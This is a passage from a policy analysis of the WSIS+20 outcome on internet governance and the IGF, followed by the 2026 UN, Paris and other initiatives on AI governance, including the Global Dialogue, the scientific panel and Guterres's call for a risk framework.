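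When the outcome was adopted, Russia rejected three paragraphs, none of them from the section on internet governance. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a body of mostly post-Soviet communications administrations, counted that section as a success. According to the RCC's *WSIS+20 Review Concludes as UN General Assembly Adopts Final Resolution by Consensus* (2025), the outcome favours "a multilateral approach to Internet governance". But paragraph 91 says "multi-stakeholder", and the word "multilateral" does not appear in the section. This may be a translation error, but it shows how easily a government can report its own version of the result.

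African participants had practical reasons to support a permanent IGF. Olufuye, speaking for the Africa ICT Alliance, which has members in more than 40 countries, welcomed the decision and suggested using national and regional forums to review both WSIS and the Global Digital Compact. He praised Nigeria for bringing what he called Africa's first truly multistakeholder delegation to the General Assembly. Nigeria also aligned itself with the G77's statement of reservations, which shows that a country can support the forum and also support a stronger role for governments.

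### What governments obtained

Those who wanted enhanced cooperation put into practice obtained very little. Paragraph 91 still refers to it, and paragraph 92 mentions the second working group but not its failure. Neither paragraph defines the process, assigns it to a body or sets a date for returning to it. The commitment in the next paragraph, 93, also became weaker. Rev.2 would have committed governments to improving the "coordination" of the activities of international organisations and other stakeholders, but the adopted text refers only to improving "cooperation" between them.

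The IGF did better, because paragraph 99 makes it a permanent UN forum, with a secretariat in UN DESA and "appropriate staffing and resources, in accordance with United Nations budgetary procedures". Just before the adoption, the UN Secretariat estimated the cost of paragraphs 99 and 103 at $1,429,100. Of this, $1,266,400 was for UN DESA, including six posts, from a director down to two general service staff. Most of the rest was for conference services. Costs from 2027 on would go into each year's proposed budget.

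The Secretariat warned that it could carry out its new tasks only if enough cash was available, so approved posts may remain unfilled. In paragraph 103, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding during the same session, but does not name the sources. Until then, the forum had relied heavily on voluntary donors, including the Internet Society.

The G77's most tangible gain is in paragraph 101, on dialogue among governments within the IGF. The table compares UN DESA's Rev.2, Rev.3 and Rev.4 with the adopted text.

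| Version | What the IGF should do | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Rev.2, 3 December (paragraph 102) | Broaden participation; no separate dialogue | All stakeholders, with attention to developing countries |
| Rev.3, 11 December | Consider "a segment" for dialogue and report on progress | Governments "and other stakeholder groups", talking to each other |
| Rev.4, 13 December | Work on establishing "a segment" for dialogue; no report | Governments among themselves, "open to the participation of all stakeholders" |
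| Adopted text, 17 December | Work on "establishing and facilitating a dialogue" | Governments among themselves, "with the participation of all stakeholders" |

The largest change came between Rev.3 and Rev.4, when a conversation between governments and everyone else became one among governments. In the last round, negotiators removed "segment", which suggests a fixed place in the programme, and replaced "open to" with "with", so the presence of others now reads as part of the format rather than just a possibility.

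Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted that the language on an "intergovernmental segment" had been weakened. Iran complained that paragraph 101 omitted the group's concerns and that something had been removed at the final stage, probably the same wording. Paragraph 101 does not specify who will convene the dialogue, how often it will meet or whether it may adopt conclusions.

### Can the two models work together?

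One reading of this result is that the two models complement each other. Esterhuysen described enhanced cooperation and the multistakeholder approach as separate, legitimate processes that can strengthen one another. She pointed to ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, which gives governments a voice of their own inside a multistakeholder organisation. Another participant in the July panel, whom the transcript calls only Wolfgang, said that governments need a space to talk among themselves on an equal footing, embedded in a multistakeholder environment. He also warned that some governments still wanted to return to oversight and control. Paragraph 101 comes close to the arrangement he described.

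This arrangement is plausible while the participants only talk, but it becomes harder once somebody has to decide, because the roles are difficult to separate. The Tunis Agenda keeps governments out of technical matters that do not affect public policy, but many technical decisions do affect it. Removing a domain name, for example, is a routine operation for a registry, but it may also censor speech or enforce a sanction. Governments could claim authority over much of the network's daily operation if they decide everything that touches public policy, but their equal footing means little if they decide only what nobody else considers technical.

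A critic of the UN might go further and argue that it has now absorbed the IGF. The forum has a permanent place in the UN system, its staff work in a UN department, and its budget increasingly depends on governments. The change is smaller than it sounds, since the Secretary-General has convened the forum from the start. Permanence probably makes the IGF harder to abolish, because governments can no longer put pressure on it when its mandate comes up for renewal every ten years. But regular UN funding gives them another means of pressure, because they can cut the forum's money in any budget.

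Russia was not satisfied with paragraph 101 and continued to press its case at the ITU in 2026. In proposals for the future agenda of the ITU's working group on internet policy, it argued that no universal legal agreement governs the internet and that the internet's cross-border nature calls for "international and even global regulation". This lends some support to the worry that governments dissatisfied with WSIS will turn to bodies where states have more control. But changing the venue does not produce agreement. In an earlier paper proposing a questionnaire to member states, Russia itself described the ITU group as a platform for "uncompromising and inconclusive discussions".

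## The same dispute over artificial intelligence

The outcome document covers artificial intelligence in paragraphs 84 to 87. In paragraph 91, the UN General Assembly agreed that internet governance must remain global and multistakeholder, but it adopted no equivalent sentence for AI. Who should make the rules is therefore even less settled for AI than for the internet.

In paragraph 84, governments merely "note" the approaches to AI governance in the Global Digital Compact. In paragraph 85, they encourage partnerships to train people and widen access to open models, training data and computing power. Paragraph 86 contains the only new task, which was for the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI to map the UN's existing AI training, fill gaps through measures such as research programmes and a fellowship for government officials, and report to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in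 2026. In paragraph 87, governments note the ongoing work to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and "welcome" the Dialogue.

The General Assembly had already created both bodies in August 2025, in resolution 79/325, so paragraph 87 changed nothing about them. The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations in its first report because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

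The Dialogue is open to all 193 member states and to companies, civil society, academics and the technical community. It meets for up to two days a year, and its main task is to hold "open, transparent and inclusive discussions", according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Neither the Dialogue nor the panel can make binding decisions. The panel has a three-year mandate, while the Dialogue is currently mandated to hold only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

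### What governments wanted on AI

The G77 and China treated AI mainly as a matter of development. They asked for a UN research programme, a fellowship, technology transfer to developing countries and a step towards a global AI fund. In their marked-up copy of the zero draft, they also wanted "enabling regulations and compliance mechanisms" for the risks of AI and other new technologies.

Paragraph 86 includes the fellowship and the research programmes, but the AI section contains neither a fund nor a commitment to transfer technology. Paragraph 13, on the risks of new technologies, does not mention compliance. At the adoption, Iraq, speaking for the group, regretted that the text also omitted the group's request for reporting on how AI and automation affect employment.

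According to the Digital Watch transcript, India said the fellowship could be "a game-changer" for countries of the Global South. The United States opposed the fellowship and the research programme as "more bureaucracy" and objected to any reference to the panel. It did not name the Dialogue among its objections, which may help explain why governments could welcome the Dialogue but only note the panel.

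The fellowship has so far been too modest to justify either reaction. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* records a session at the Dialogue in July 2026 where UN officials reported on paragraph 86. They had counted 623 initiatives across 66 UN entities, but only 87 of the initiatives involved more than one entity. They presented a web page that gathers existing courses and fellowships, but announced no new UN-wide fellowship.

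The United States opposes a UN role in governing AI but still cooperates with other governments on it. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on a pro-growth approach to AI, at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains. In September, President Trump brought together executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). This is consistent with the American view that the UN should not set norms for the internet. But AI has no counterpart to ICANN or the internet's standards bodies, so in practice the alternative to the UN is a mix of companies and chosen allies.

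The European Union moved further from its position on the internet. In 2025 it had argued that governments understood the internet too poorly to manage it alone. It has a binding law on AI, the AI Act, although it has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Delivering the EU's statement to the Dialogue, the European Commission official Roberto Viola stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. The EU therefore supports the kind of UN panel that the United States did not want the outcome document to mention.

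China is working both inside and outside the UN. It is among more than 20 countries that have nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI training, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). It is also setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025 and 29 countries agreed to establish in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that speakers at an expert meeting that month noted the absence of Western countries and the small number of African ones, and described the organisation as more about optics than clear commitments. China wants to lead an institution on AI itself, whereas it could leave most of the argument over the internet to the G77.

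The table compares the positions on the two subjects.

| Actor | Internet governance | AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Multistakeholder model, without UN endorsement | No UN norm-setting; voluntary arrangements with companies and allies |
| European Union | UN text affirming the multistakeholder model | Binding law at home and a UN scientific baseline |
| G77 and China | Stronger dialogue among governments | UN help with skills, money and technology |
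| China | Larger role for states, mostly argued through the G77 | UN cooperation and a new organisation based in Shanghai |
| Civil society coalitions | Human rights and shared participation | The same, with binding duties for companies |

### How far the comparison with the internet holds

Some supporters of multistakeholder governance want to apply its methods to AI. A panellist at the Dialogue, identified only as Jason in the United Nations transcript, pointed out that developers build most large language models from internet data, deliver them over the internet and increasingly use it to connect them. He concluded that AI governance could draw on more than twenty years of experience with the internet. He wanted every new commission or process on AI to follow the São Paulo Guidelines, and human rights law to serve as a common standard.

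The argument about speed also appears in the AI debate. Another panellist, who works with AI companies, warned that rules could be outdated by the time governments finalise them. She wanted common standards for evaluating models, but more flexible rules for using them, because a hospital and a bank face different risks.

These are good reasons to consult widely, but shared infrastructure does not determine who should decide. Online banking also runs over the internet, and governments still write banking law. The case for sharing decisions about the internet is that non-governmental bodies already coordinated it before WSIS and that its networks need each other's agreement to connect. An AI company can train and release a model without the agreement of its competitors or the people the model affects.

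Control is also far more concentrated. In its first report, the UN panel estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. In the APC blog post, the adviser to the WSIS review writes that the balance between stakeholders has changed since the summit, as large data corporations have come to dominate the wider economy. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI's future should not be left to "the whims of a few billionaires", as UN India (2026) reports.

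A private-sector seat in internet governance may therefore go to a small network operator who knows whether a proposed rule would work, while one in AI governance is likely to go to a company that the rule is supposed to restrain. In July 2026 the ITU helped to launch the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members. It brings together heads of state and government, heads of UN agencies and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. The commission would meet a loose definition of "multistakeholder", although civil society is not one of these three groups.

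Leaving the companies out would create a different problem, because they know things that governments do not. Participants in the expert meeting described by Tanner and colleagues complained that outsiders can see little of how leading AI companies manage risks beyond what the companies publish. But governments can require companies to disclose information without giving them a share in decisions. California's SB 53 provides for public reporting on four categories of risk. This option is much less useful to countries with no large AI company and little market power. That is one reason for them to want a forum where they have an equal voice.

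IT for Change, a civil society organisation that spoke just before the outcome document was adopted, rejected corporate leadership altogether. Its representative described a worker in India who folds towels hundreds of times a day with a camera on their head, producing training data for an AI that will never help with the worker's own problems. The organisation called for "an international AI constitution predicated on global democracy" and a global mechanism for assessing new technologies. It also wanted levies on technology companies to help pay for digital infrastructure.

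This proposal does not fit neatly into either model. A constitution would need public authority behind it, but a treaty written by governments, including some that their citizens cannot remove, would not be very democratic. In its short statement, IT for Change did not explain who would draft or enforce the constitution. Its diagnosis is more convincing than its remedy, since the worker has no more influence among diplomats than among executives.

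### The Geneva Dialogue in July 2026

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. Six months of consultations beforehand had produced more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This division is between governments and everyone else, whereas the usual one over the internet is between two camps of governments.

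CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended the dialogue, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 stakeholder organisations. The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

The programme included both governments and other stakeholders, but gave governments more time. For the first day, eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) schedules a two-hour plenary for governments and a one-hour multistakeholder plenary. The co-chairs had invited both states and other stakeholders to apply to lead the smaller thematic discussions that followed (Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*). The Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society organisation,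 gave a keynote address in the governmental segment.

Five civil society coalitions assessed the meeting in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs for bringing diverse groups into the Dialogue, but found that opportunities for direct exchange between governments and others "remained limited". The coalitions considered women and Indigenous Peoples, among others, underrepresented. They asked the UN to help participants get visas, especially those from the Global South, and to confirm speakers' places and announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead. They also wanted people who could not attend or did not get the floor to have a way to contribute.

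Besides access, the coalitions wanted the Dialogue to prepare the ground for "binding public accountability standards", along with bans or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance and harmful social scoring. They were asking states to use their power against companies, whereas in internet governance civil society groups often defend shared decision-making as a protection against states. They also insisted that human rights law should limit the states.

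The outcome was a summary by the two co-chairs. The coalitions had asked them to include the bans and a "precautionary approach" as the baseline for developing AI. CADE lists capacity, human rights, the protection of children and multistakeholder engagement among the recurring themes. It lists neither of the coalitions' requests, but its account is short and may have left them out. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN Innovation Network, presents the co-chairs' findings as areas of "emerging convergence". Outsiders can influence the agenda and the discussion, but two diplomats decide which conclusions are recorded. Their control over the summary matters less than the closed negotiations of December 2025 did, because the summary commits nobody.

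Participants in the expert meeting later in July disagreed about the value of the Dialogue. Several saw it as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The civil society coalitions recommended that the co-chairs of the next session attend the IGF, which falls about midway between the two Dialogues, to consult other groups and develop the agenda. This would give the newly permanent forum some influence over AI policy but no decision-making power.

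### The Paris Call and the Secretary-General's proposal

In November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron and the UN Secretary-General each proposed a way to move from discussing AI to setting common rules for it. Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and experts on 9 November. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration that governments and companies signed together.

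The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society and research organisations, including LawZero, the group of Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel. The declaration remained open to others, and a list published a day later in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI and the four organisations.

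The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and a public repository of non-sensitive evaluation results. Developers agreed to disclose known risks and to maintain ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and also notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

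Guterres made his proposal on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. He urged member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. He suggested that countries might start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)).

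The next day he told the Security Council that states should use the Dialogue and the panel to build this cooperation. He also said that AI makers should be accountable, like those in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

Under Guterres's plan, states would write rules that companies would have to follow, whereas in Paris companies helped make the commitments that apply to them. The Paris Call is therefore closer to the multistakeholder model, but it is a poor example of an open process, since the host chose whom to invite and most developing countries were absent. A UN framework would give those countries a vote. The two approaches also overlap. Both include independent evaluation, and the Paris signatories cited a September Security Council meeting as part of the groundwork for their own cooperation.

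Guterres cannot open negotiations himself, and neither the Dialogue nor the panel can adopt a framework. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to persuade governments to meet the deadline. Experts at the July meeting had already doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues.

The Paris Call has a similar gap. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions. Its one practical advantage is that it obtained promises from American companies without Washington's agreement. But a company can interpret "where appropriate" narrowly, or withdraw. The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this has little force in countries where the authorities have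 set none.
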